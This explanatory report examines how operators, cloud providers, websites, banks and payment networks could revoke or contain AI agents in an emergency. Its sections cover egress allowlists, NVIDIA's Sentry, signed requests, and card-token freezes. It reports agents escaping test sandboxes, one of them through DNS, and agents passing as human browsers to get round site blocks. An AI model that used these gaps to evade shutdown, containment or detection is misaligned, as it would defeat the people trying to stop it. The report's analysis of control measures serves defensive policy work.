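If the employer withdraws both links to C, its authority reaches only A and B, and C and D should stop. Software can easily get this wrong by working out the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph and then combining the results. Neither withdrawal stops any agent on its own, so the software leaves C and D running. A mass revocation would withdraw many links at once, so this mistake could leave many agents active.

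If D belongs to another company, a command that covers only the employer's own systems may stop C but miss D.

To test the rule, the researchers ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisations. Cutting whole branches would have wrongly stopped shared agents in 320 cases, and VERA preserved the agents in all of them. These were test workflows, so the figures do not show how common shared agents are in business. VERA also leaves open how the revocation reaches other companies.

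An emergency order might not need this precision. If it covered all the employer's agents, the employer could withdraw the two links at the top, and A, B, C and D would all lose their authority. The rule is more useful when an order covers only some agents, such as those that run on one model. Even then, if A had been compromised, the employer might want to stop C too until somebody had checked what A told it to do.

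### Agents that use their owner's login

None of these methods can single out an agent that has no credential of its own. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that when an agent uses a person's credential, every later log records the agent's actions as that person's. The airline or email provider can then revoke only the person's own access.

The Lisbon agent booked its hotel this way, in the employee's own browser session. The hotel could end all her sessions, but she would have to log in again to change the booking herself. An agent that still controlled the browser would then regain access. Her employer could instead disable her whole account, but she would also lose any chatbot that she reached through the company login.

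South recommends giving agents delegated authority, which means an agent proves that it acts for a named user but remains identifiable as separate from that user. A service could then cancel the agent's access without cancelling the user's. This works best when the agent connects through an API. Agents that operate a browser or a desktop bypass those controls. South also found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a team whose members may have different permissions, such as an agent in a shared chat channel.

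## Can cloud providers block agents' outbound network traffic?

A cloud provider can block outbound traffic from any machine it rents out, and the block works even on an agent that uses its owner's login. If the provider leaves the agent's connection to its model open, people can still chat with it. But providers mostly rent out general-purpose machines and don't know which ones run agents, and they can't block the traffic of an agent on somebody's laptop.

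### Rules for a single agent

A server with internet access can usually contact any address unless somebody restricts it. With egress control, the operator sets a default-deny rule that blocks all of an agent's outgoing connections except those to an allowlist of destinations it needs. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment with a separate allowlist for each type of agent. Research agents could reach Anthropic's model, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents could reach the same model and two messaging services. The system blocked and logged every other connection.

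*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this control belongs in the network because an agent manipulated by an attacker cannot reliably block its own leaks. The paper adds that a network rule can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from sending the wrong data to an approved one. If the Lisbon agent's allowlist includes the employee's email provider, the agent can still email anybody. An emergency allowlist would therefore have to be much shorter than the everyday one.

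Allowlists suit agents with predictable jobs. Blaxel, a company that hosts agents, says in its guide *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* that a research agent that opens arbitrary web pages cannot work behind a fixed list. Some operators set no limits. The two systems in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) both let agents run arbitrary code and make outbound connections.

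An outbound proxy gives finer control. This program receives all of the agent's traffic and checks each request before forwarding it. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), built for training AI models, can apply different rules to different pages of one website and to different types of request. With such a proxy, an operator could let the Lisbon agent read an airline's fares but refuse the request that submits a booking.

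A block also has to close connections that are already open. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so an agent halfway through a long upload could finish it. The *Avalon-M1* proxy closes every connection opened under the old rules before it confirms the change. Operators should test that a block works. *Sandman* (2026) describes a live check of a training service in which all six workloads labelled "egress-denied" reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software installed the block.

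### What the provider can see and change

A provider runs the network that its customers' machines use, so it can drop a machine's traffic without the customer's help. It can also see which addresses the machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends. It usually cannot read the contents, because most traffic is encrypted.

An encrypted web connection normally reveals the destination's domain name when it opens. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for agents that reads this name and blocks connections to any domain not on its list, without decrypting the traffic. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer technique, hides the name, and Blaxel notes that such filters then can't identify the destination.

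To filter by page or type of request, the provider would have to decrypt the traffic, which requires the customer's machine to trust the inspector's certificate. The developers in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) could install such a certificate because they ran the sandboxes (isolated environments for agents) themselves. A provider that only rents out the machine would normally have to ask the customer to install one.

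| Measure | What it stops | Does the provider need the customer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the customer's account | Everything the customer runs there, including any chatbot | No |
| Block all traffic from one machine | The agent's tools and its requests to an outside model | No |
| Block everything except the model and the chat service | The agent's direct connections to other services | Often, to learn which addresses to spare |
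| Refuse certain pages or types of request | Chosen actions, such as bookings | Usually, to decrypt the traffic |

### Two paths out of the machine

Conversation can survive an egress block because the model's replies and the agent's actions travel over different connections:

```
Hosted agent
  Conversation:  person <-> chat service <-> harness on cloud machine <-> model
  Actions:       harness on cloud machine --X   airline, email, bank
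                                (the cloud provider blocks here)

Agent on a laptop
  Conversation:  person <-> harness on laptop <-> model in the cloud
  Actions:       harness on laptop --> home or office internet --> airline, email, bank
                                (the cloud provider cannot block here)
```

In the healthcare deployment, every type of agent had Anthropic's model on its allowlist. If an operator deleted all the other entries, the agents could still exchange text with the model. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) makes it even simpler to separate tool access from model access. The agent can reach only the address look-up system (DNS), one model, and a gateway that leads to its tools, so closing the gateway would cut off the tools and leave the model connected.

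The agent's reply also has to get back to the user. *Network architecture*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a sample design in which the service that receives users' requests sits outside the agent's filtered network. A block on the agent's outbound traffic would leave that service running. Browser Use, a company whose agents operate web browsers, hosts its agents on AWS and sends their model traffic through an internal proxy. A separate rule allows connections to the public web. Without that rule, an agent would lose contact with its browser but not with its model.

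An egress block does not stop tools that the AI developer runs on its own servers. If the model can search the web from there, the agent's machine sends only a request to the model, over the connection that the block leaves open. Only the developer can switch that search off. DNS is another weak point, and OpenAI's test agent got out through it in September. The AWS sample includes a filter that looks up only approved domains, but it also has an observation mode that logs requests for other domains without blocking them, so somebody has to switch it to enforcement.

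When an agent runs on a laptop, its harness sends tool calls over a home or office connection that the cloud provider does not control. But the agent usually still depends on a model in the cloud. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents behind a proxy that allowed only 205 domains. The researchers also had to let each harness reach its vendor, which meant Anthropic for Claude Code and ChatGPT's main web domain for Codex.

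The cloud company that hosts the model could stop a laptop agent by cutting off the model, but this would also cut off the many people who use the same model for conversation. Filtering by domain name has the same problem, because Codex shares a domain with OpenAI's chatbot and an office network that blocked it would block both. OpenAI can see what is being requested each time, so it is much better placed to refuse Codex and keep the chatbot running.

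Some laptop agents do not need the cloud. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package, for example, runs OpenClaw with open models on a personal computer. The user's internet provider, or the websites and banks that the agent contacts, would have to refuse its traffic instead. For now, an agent like this will usually be weaker than one that uses a hosted model.

### NVIDIA's cut-off outside the agent's machine

An agent that takes control of the machine it runs on could switch off blocking software on that machine. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform adds a second control on separate hardware. It launched on September 28, 2026, after several AI developers reported that agents had broken out of their test environments.

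The platform has two parts, OpenShell and the optional Sentry. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. A supervisor program paired with the sandbox checks the agent's outbound requests against the operator's rules (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic.

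In NVIDIA's design, all traffic between the agent's server and the model passes through the BlueField-4. NVIDIA (2026) explains that this lets Sentry enforce its rules even if the agent has taken over the server's main software. Sentry decrypts and inspects the agent's traffic, and checks the memory of the agent's environment for signs of tampering.

NVIDIA says that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary (Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*). This is the vendor's own figure, and it applies to a machine where Sentry is already installed and the agent has broken an existing rule. In a mass revocation, people would first have to decide which agents to stop and send new rules to every operator. NVIDIA also says that connecting to ServiceNow, a maker of business software,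 lets a company revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds.

Sentry's rules cover access to models, tools and data, so an operator could block an agent's tools and leave the model available. Cutting the connection to the model would stop the agent completely, and the employee could no longer talk to it. She could still use a public chatbot that runs elsewhere.

Mascellino reports that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft. On December 1, NVIDIA named IBM, Palantir and Perplexity among the companies that have adopted OpenShell. These companies may not use Sentry, which needs BlueField-4 hardware. Each operator sets its own rules, so a mass cut-off would still require many companies to act.

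Relying on one supplier is also risky. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, points out that nearly every AI workload runs on NVIDIA's code, so a serious flaw in it puts the whole industry at risk. In 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in another NVIDIA product that let programs escape their containers, a common kind of sandbox.

### Which machines run agents?

A provider would have to find every agent on its network before it could block them all. The machine that runs the Lisbon agent looks much like any other small server making encrypted connections.

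Traffic to an AI model is one clue that a machine runs an agent. AWS maintains a list of AI and machine learning domains, which customers can use to filter their own traffic. But a connection to one of these domains isn't proof of an agent, since a translation program or a help-desk chatbot may use the same model. An agent that runs a model on its own machine would not produce this traffic.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many machines, because most machines do not run agents. Suppose a provider has a million machines and 20,000 of them run agents. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 3% of other machines would flag 19,000 machines that run agents and 29,400 that don't, so most of the machines the provider cut off would be the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever agents are a small share of what a provider hosts.

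Blocking agents' outbound traffic is easier when the customer uses a service made for agents, such as AWS's AgentCore. By default, AgentCore runs agents on a network that AWS manages, according to Classmethod's *I confirmed the behavior of ENIs when running Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, so AWS knows where they are and controls their route to the internet. Customers can instead attach an agent to their own private network, where it has no internet access unless they add it, as Classmethod's *AgentCore Runtime VPC Mode Network Requirements Summary* explains. A customer who wanted to avoid a cut-off could move the agent to an ordinary rented machine.

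Tags could help identify which agents to block if customers cooperate. Since September 2025, AgentCore customers have been able to tag their agents, which AWS (2025) presents as a way to allocate costs, control access and organise resources. A company could tag its agents by model or task and then block one group. But customers choose the tags, so a provider could not rely on the tags to find every agent that runs on a particular model.

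Provider contracts deal with harmful use more than with types of software. Amazon's standard customer agreement has long allowed AWS to suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to AWS or to others. That would probably cover an agent attacking other systems, but it less clearly covers thousands of harmless agents of the same class. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would then know who rents a machine, but not what runs on it.

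### Ordinary software behind the same address

Cloud customers often put many machines behind one public internet address. The maker of the Lisbon agent might run its booking agents, its website's payment system and its payroll software this way. An outside network that blocked the address would cut off all three. The cloud provider can tell the machines apart and could block only one, but that machine may run several programs.

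Specialised agent services also make it hard to block some agents without blocking others. According to AWS documentation quoted by Classmethod, AgentCore agents with the same private network settings share a network connection. Blocking that connection would stop every agent on it, even if an order covered only those that used one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a way round this, in which each sandbox's traffic carries an identity that the outbound service can read. An operator can then treat two agents differently even when their traffic leaves through the same service.

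Suspending a whole account would do the most damage. A hospital that kept its appointment system in the same account as an agent that sorts its email would lose both. A provider could reduce the harm by telling customers to cut off their own agents by a deadline and suspending only the accounts of customers who did not, but the agents would keep running until then.

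## Can websites, software platforms, email providers and banks refuse agents?

Websites, platforms and banks can refuse agents without help from the agent's developer or owner. An airline can turn away a booking agent that runs on a laptop with a downloaded model, even though no AI developer or cloud provider could stop that agent. The owner can still chat with the model, because the airline refuses only what the agent tries to do on its site. But the airline first has to recognise the agent, and an agent working in its owner's logged-in browser can look much like the owner. Amazon says its first technical block on one such agent lasted less than a day.

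### Recognising an agent

The weakest method relies on agents to identify themselves accurately and follow instructions. Any program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, and a site can refuse requests whose string names an agent. The site can also list unwelcome programs in robots.txt, a public file of instructions for automated visitors. But an agent can send the same string as Google Chrome, and compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Amazon could not use robots.txt against Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, because Muse gave no name to list.

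Network addresses are harder to fake. OpenAI publishes the addresses that some of its agents use, so a site can admit or block them. Traffic from a data centre also stands out, since few shoppers browse from one. But an agent running on a laptop has the same address as its owner's home or office.

Behavioural detection looks for signs of automation, such as odd mouse movements, very fast form-filling or unusual browser settings. Sites often add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved every image puzzle they were given by Google's widely used system. They also found that the system relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history, which an agent has when it uses its owner's browser. DataDome, which sells bot detection, tested nearly 17,000 websites in 2025 and reported that only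 2.8% stopped all its test bots. Neither test measured how often a site can tell an agent from its owner when both use the same browser, which is the hardest case.

Stricter detection turns away more people. If a shop with 10 million visits a day wrongly flagged 1% of its human visitors, it would refuse up to 100,000 visits a day. Detectors can also attribute traffic to the wrong company. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising 3 to 6 million requests a day as ordinary Chrome traffic. Perplexity replied that nearly all of them came from other customers of a cloud browser service that it used only occasionally.

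### Signed requests

Cryptographic signatures are the strongest form of identification. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that Cloudflare engineers proposed in 2025, works like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
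3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature.

A copied signature would not work at another site, and would work only briefly at the same one. OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests, and AWS has offered signing for AgentCore's browser.

Signing would make it easy to cut off agents that identify themselves. An airline could remove one company's agents from its approved list and keep the rest. If the company withdrew its public key, its agents would fail signature checks at every site once the sites' stored copies of the key expired. The signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but not necessarily the model.

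A site treats an agent that fails the signature check, or never signs its requests, like any other unknown visitor. People's browsers don't sign their requests either, so a site that refused all unsigned requests would lose its human customers. Signing therefore lets a site admit agents it knows, but it can't keep out an agent that passes for a person.

Websites could also require proof that people's browsers and devices are genuine. Google proposed a way to do this in 2023 but dropped it that November after strong objections from privacy advocates and rival browser makers. The check would not have detected an agent controlling a genuine browser.

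Asking a person to confirm the action is more practical. A bank can require a fingerprint on the customer's phone before it sends money, whether a person or an agent filled in the form. In an emergency, sites could ask for similar confirmation at every purchase, transfer and password change. Customers would lose a few seconds each time, and agents could still read pages and prepare orders. The method fails if the agent also controls the phone or persuades the customer to approve without looking.

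### What Cloudflare could change

Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Visitors' requests pass through its network before they reach the site, so Cloudflare can filter them for millions of sites whose owners have no detection tools of their own.

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers, which copy pages in bulk for training or search, on new customers' sites unless the owner chose to admit them. It treats agents that act for a particular user differently. In August 2025, it introduced a category of "signed agents", including ChatGPT agent, which site owners can allow or block as a group. In an emergency, Cloudflare could block signed agents by default too, though owners could presumably reverse this, and agents that look like human visitors would still get through.

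Cloudflare could apply an emergency rule against agents to millions of sites in minutes, and a mistake in the rule could spread just as fast. On November 18, 2025, a database error doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot detector uses, which the company refreshes across its whole network every few minutes. The software that handles customers' traffic crashed, and many sites, including ChatGPT and X, were unavailable or unreliable for about three hours. On an older part of the network, the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked low scores also turned away people.

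### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site that cannot block an agent technically may ask a court to order the developer to stop. Amazon tried this against Perplexity over the Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on users' own machines. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step.

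Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. According to the appeal ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string that would reveal the Comet Assistant and let Amazon block it. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. It also wrote that, within 24 hours of being blocked, Perplexity had released a new version to get around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

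Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge granted an injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems while the case continued and told it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, Mondaq reports. The injunction never took effect because the judge delayed it for a week and the appeals court then paused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

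Amazon argued that a customer cannot give away a right that belongs to the site. The district judge agreed that access needed Amazon's authorisation, whatever the user had permitted, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. She relied on an earlier case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. The appeals court in that case held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly revoked the company's permission to access its site, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*.

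Perplexity argued that it never entered Amazon's computers, because the user's browser fetched the page and the Assistant worked on what the browser had already displayed, much as Apple's Safari fills in an address at checkout. Perplexity also said that login details belong to users and never reach its servers, according to MLex's *Perplexity AI says it never obtained Amazon’s data in US case* (2025). Amazon answered that Safari does not choose its own next step, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant.

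On August 4 the appeals court sided with Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. The hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Treating Perplexity's conduct as hacking might also have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges for helping. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

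The court found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon at all, so it did not decide whether a user's permission is enough to authorise access. Smith limited the ruling to the facts presented and left open a case in which a developer controls its agent more closely. An agent that runs in a browser on the developer's own servers might be such a case, because the developer's machines would then contact the site.

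The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

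Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a message that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to.

The August ruling does not require sites to admit agents, and it expressly leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. During an emergency, American websites could still block any agents they recognised, but they should not count on the hacking law to make a developer withdraw an agent that runs on users' own machines. Litigation may also be too slow, since Amazon waited four months after suing for an injunction that it held only briefly.

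### Banks

Banks have acted faster than the courts. On October 27, 2026, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Canada's largest bank, told customers that it would block other companies' personal AI agents from online banking, citing fraud and possible harm to consumers, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The block covers everything that requires a customer to log in.

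RBC gave further reasons in an internal memo. 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the bank acted after a full security review and feared legal liability and that agents would do more than the customer expected. A week earlier, its chief executive had said that the bank was considering a ban on Muse.

Other Canadian banks have similar policies. Bank of Montreal does not let agents use its digital services or carry out transactions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). CIBC and TD were also blocking agents by November 2, according to MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

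In the United States, Morgan Stanley has started blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. JPMorgan has also refused card payments by agents. Most of the agents that banks had found were using a customer's login with that customer's permission. Most banks still forbid this, because they require customers to log in to their accounts themselves. Some agents had also contacted call centres, which a block on the website would not prevent.

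These blocks may not work well. Mills's sources said that many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity, and one executive said that banks struggle even to tell one agent from another. RBC announced its policy but gave no figure for how many agents it catches. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quotes Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, who thinks banks are right to limit agents until agents carry verifiable credentials.

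Most American banks already allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, in which an agent can see balances but cannot move money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have long had such access, and it would still let a customer ask a chatbot about spending. If a bank gave agents a separate read-only connection, it could close that connection without locking the customer out. Open banking laws in some countries require banks to share data with services their customers choose, which could limit how far a bank may refuse agents.

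### Email and software platforms

Email providers limit how many messages an account can send, mainly to stop spam. A personal Gmail account can send about 500 messages a day and a Google Workspace account 2,000. If a user exceeds the limit, Google suspends sending for up to 24 hours. An agent would need five days to email 10,000 people from one Workspace account.

These caps do little against a large class of agents. A million agents that each sent 400 messages a day from personal accounts would send 400 million in total without exceeding any limit. In an emergency, Google could set a much lower cap for mail sent through its programming interface, where it can see which application holds the token, without changing the limit on the Gmail website. Agents that type into the website would avoid this lower cap. Suspending the account would stop them, but the owner would lose their email and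 perhaps the password-reset messages for other services.

The provider that receives the mail can refuse it too. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them and keep spam complaints low. Websites cannot require Web Bot Auth from every visitor in the same way while human visitors' requests remain unsigned. But email authentication proves only which domain sent a message, so an agent that uses its owner's Gmail account passes.

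Software platforms have more control when agents connect through an API, because the platform issues the key and sets the terms. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service, banned bulk export of its data through the API. It also limited new commercial apps outside its official marketplace to one request a minute for message history, of up to 15 messages. At that rate, an agent would need more than four and a half days to read a channel with 100,000 messages. The limit slows an agent but doesn't cancel its credentials, and Slack exempts apps that a company builds for its own use.

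Terms of service that aren't backed by a technical limit mainly give the platform grounds to close an account. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned "buy-for-me" agents that place orders without human review. A buyer's agent can break that rule unnoticed if it behaves enough like the buyer.

### Protecting accounts or protecting market share

Critics object that refusing agents lets large platforms keep out competitors. Mondaq reports that Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. An agent told to find the cheapest kettle has no reason to favor sponsored results. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, treats the dispute partly as a contest over who owns the customer relationship when an agent buys on the customer's behalf.

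Amazon's conduct partly supports the objection. It launched shopping agents in 2025, and in January 2026 independent retailers complained that its "Buy for Me" feature had listed their products without permission. Slack's owner, Salesforce, also sells AI agents. Meta, which wanted Muse to have access to Amazon, barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service in January 2026. Italy's competition authority had ordered it to suspend that rule the month before.

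The platforms reply that they must protect their customers' accounts. Amazon told reporters that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited: Perplexity said that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and the only example involving a shopping site did not involve Amazon.

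Banks have a better case for refusing agents because a mistaken transfer may be impossible to recover, but there is little public evidence of harm there either. Mills relied mostly on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Refusal also means customers miss out on money that agents could save them, as Forster (2026) notes in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*.

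Protecting accounts is a much clearer reason to refuse payments, transfers and password changes than to refuse price comparisons. A platform that blocks other companies' agents from low-risk tasks while letting its own agents do them is probably protecting its business. An emergency order could guard against this by covering the platform's own agents on the same terms and setting an end date.

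## Where could card networks and payment processors freeze agent spending?

Card issuers, card networks and payment processors can each decline an agent's purchase. If the agent pays with its own token, they can freeze that token while the owner's card keeps working. They have much less control over an agent that types in its owner's card number, because the payment looks like any other online purchase. By November 2026 JPMorgan was blocking such payments, but agents were already using cards from several other large banks.

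### Where a card payment can fail

When the agent buys the Lisbon flight, the airline's payment processor sends the card issuer an authorisation request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The issuer usually answers within a few seconds, and a freeze after approval does not by itself undo the purchase.

| Who can decline | When | What they could block |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplies the agent's payment token | Before checkout, when the agent asks for the token | Any agent it has registered |
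| The merchant | At checkout | Agents it recognises in its own shop |
| The payment processor | When the merchant submits the payment | Payments to all the merchants it serves |
| The card network | While it passes the request to the issuer | Payments on its cards from any bank |
| The card issuer | When it decides whether to approve | Payments by its own customers |

A payment token is a substitute card number that the network can match to the real card. Phone wallets have used such tokens for years. StraitsX's *Token Lifecycle*, a guide from a card company, explains that an opercan suspend a token and later reactivate it, or deactivate it permanently, without changing the card's status. If her bank suspended the agent's token, the employee could still buy the ticket herself with the same card. Suspension also suits a short emergency better, because deactivation would require every customer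 to set up a new token afterwards.

Card issuers have quickly blocked a whole category of purchases before. Morris (2018), in *Major Banks Ban Buying Bitcoin With Your Credit Card*, reported that Bank of America began blocking cryptocurrency purchases on a Friday and JPMorgan followed on Saturday. By Sunday, most large American credit card issuers had a ban. Issuers can identify these purchases largely by the merchant category code, a number in the authorisation request that gives the seller's line of business. That code would not identify purchases by agents, which buy from the same airlines and shops as people do, so issuers would need some other sign that an agent is paying.

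### Mastercard and Visa

Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025 (Mastercard, 2025). An agent has to register and pass verification before it can pay, and it then uses an "Agentic Token" instead of the card number. The customer, the merchant and the issuer can all recognise the payment as an agent's. According to *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a guide by the payments company Eco, each token is tied to one agent and limited to one session and one merchant, and the scheme reached all American Mastercard holders in November 2025.

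A bank that issues cards can recognise agents' payments, so it could decline all of them for its own customers without Mastercard's help. Mastercard could also stop supplying the tokens for these payments without asking the banks.

In June 2026, Mastercard added Agent Pay for Machines, which lets software pay other software automatically (Mastercard, 2026). For example, a logistics agent could buy temperature data for a shipment. Some payments would be worth only a fraction of a cent. Every agent has a credential, and the system enforces spending limits that the agent's owner sets. Payments can settle through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins, so a freeze on cards alone would not stop all of them.

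At this speed, a spending limit may do more good than an emergency order. Suppose a faulty agent makes 50 payments a second, each worth a tenth of a cent, and a freeze takes ten minutes to arrive. The agent would make 30,000 payments but spend only $30, so a $20 limit would stop it before the freeze did. Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement, so sellers would presumably keep payments made before the freeze.

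Visa's scheme is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. According to its integration guide, a company with a single branded agent can join directly and receive its own Token Requestor ID, the number it uses to obtain tokens. Smaller companies can join through an "Agent Enabler", which holds one ID for all of them. Agents also register their signing keys, and Visa checks an agent's signature each time the agent retrieves a payment credential.

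Visa could therefore refuse the credential before the agent reaches the checkout. Withdrawing an enabler's ID would cut off every company behind it, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong. Visa could probably cut off a single company instead, because the enabler must state in each request which company it is acting for. Enablers also have to register these companies under the type "AI_AGENT", which Visa could in principle use to refuse all of them at once. A company that lost its registration could not quickly return under a new name, because connecting to Visa's test system takes about ten business days and Visa must approve each later stage.

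Merchants can recognise Visa-approved agents too. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that each agent that passes vetting receives its own signature key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how merchants check the signature against the agent's public key, much as websites do with Web Bot Auth. If Visa withdrew the key, merchants would no longer recognise the agent as approved, but they might still serve it as an unknown visitor.

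Visa also offers businesses a single connection through which agents can pay with Visa and non-Visa cards. By closing it, Visa could stop some payments on its rivals' cards too. These controls have probably not been used much at scale. In April 2026 Visa was still expanding a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants.

Neither network could easily freeze only the agents that run on a particular model. Companies registering with Visa give their name, address and tax number on the form, but not the model. Models differ greatly in how safely they spend money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested models on 26 payment tasks designed to trick them. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two. In nine cases that involved a second charge for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 always refused to pay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 always paid. To freeze only the agents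 that use an unsafe model, a network would have to ask each agent's maker which model the agent runs on.

### OpenAI and Stripe's payment tokens

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. By October it powered Instant Checkout, which let people buy from shops without leaving ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*. When the user confirms a purchase, ChatGPT obtains a Shared Payment Token from Stripe and passes it to the shop. The token works only with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time, so it would be of little use to an agent trying to spend the money elsewhere.

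The protocol has no central register of agents. OpenAI decides which of its products can buy things, and Stripe decides whether to issue tokens to OpenAI. The platform that created a token can revoke it before the shop uses it. Stripe could also refuse to issue more tokens to a platform, which would stop all of that platform's purchases through Stripe. But other processors can support the protocol, so no single company could stop every agent that uses it.

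Freezing Instant Checkout would mostly stop purchases that a person had just approved, which an order against autonomous spending could leave alone. SiliconANGLE's *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to build Visa's payment tools into its products. With these tools, agents can start payments within limits such as a spending cap, without the user checking out each time. An order would have to distinguish these payments from Instant Checkout purchases, although both involve the same company and possibly the same card.

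### An AP2 purchase while the user is away

Google's AP2 is an open protocol for proving what a user has allowed an agent to buy. It works with different payment methods and relies on mandates, which are signed records of the user's permission. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has chosen a purchase, and a closed mandate covers one exact purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the Lisbon agent could buy the flight like this:

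1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They might list acceptable flights and set a maximum price. They also contain the agent's public key and should have an expiry time.
2. The employee reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software and not by an AI model. Once she approves them, the agent receives the signed mandates and stores them, and she can go offline.
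3. The agent finds a suitable flight, and the airline sends it a signed checkout that lists the ticket and price.
4. The agent creates two closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the price or the ticket.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the closed payment mandate against the employee's limits. If they match, it gives the agent a payment credential. The card network may make the same check.
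6. The airline confirms that this is the checkout it sent and that the purchase is within the limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts, which also record any refusal.

The credential provider is best placed to freeze many agents, because it may serve millions of customers and can block a payment before the merchant can charge anyone. The trusted surface can stop agents from getting new permissions, but not from using those already signed.

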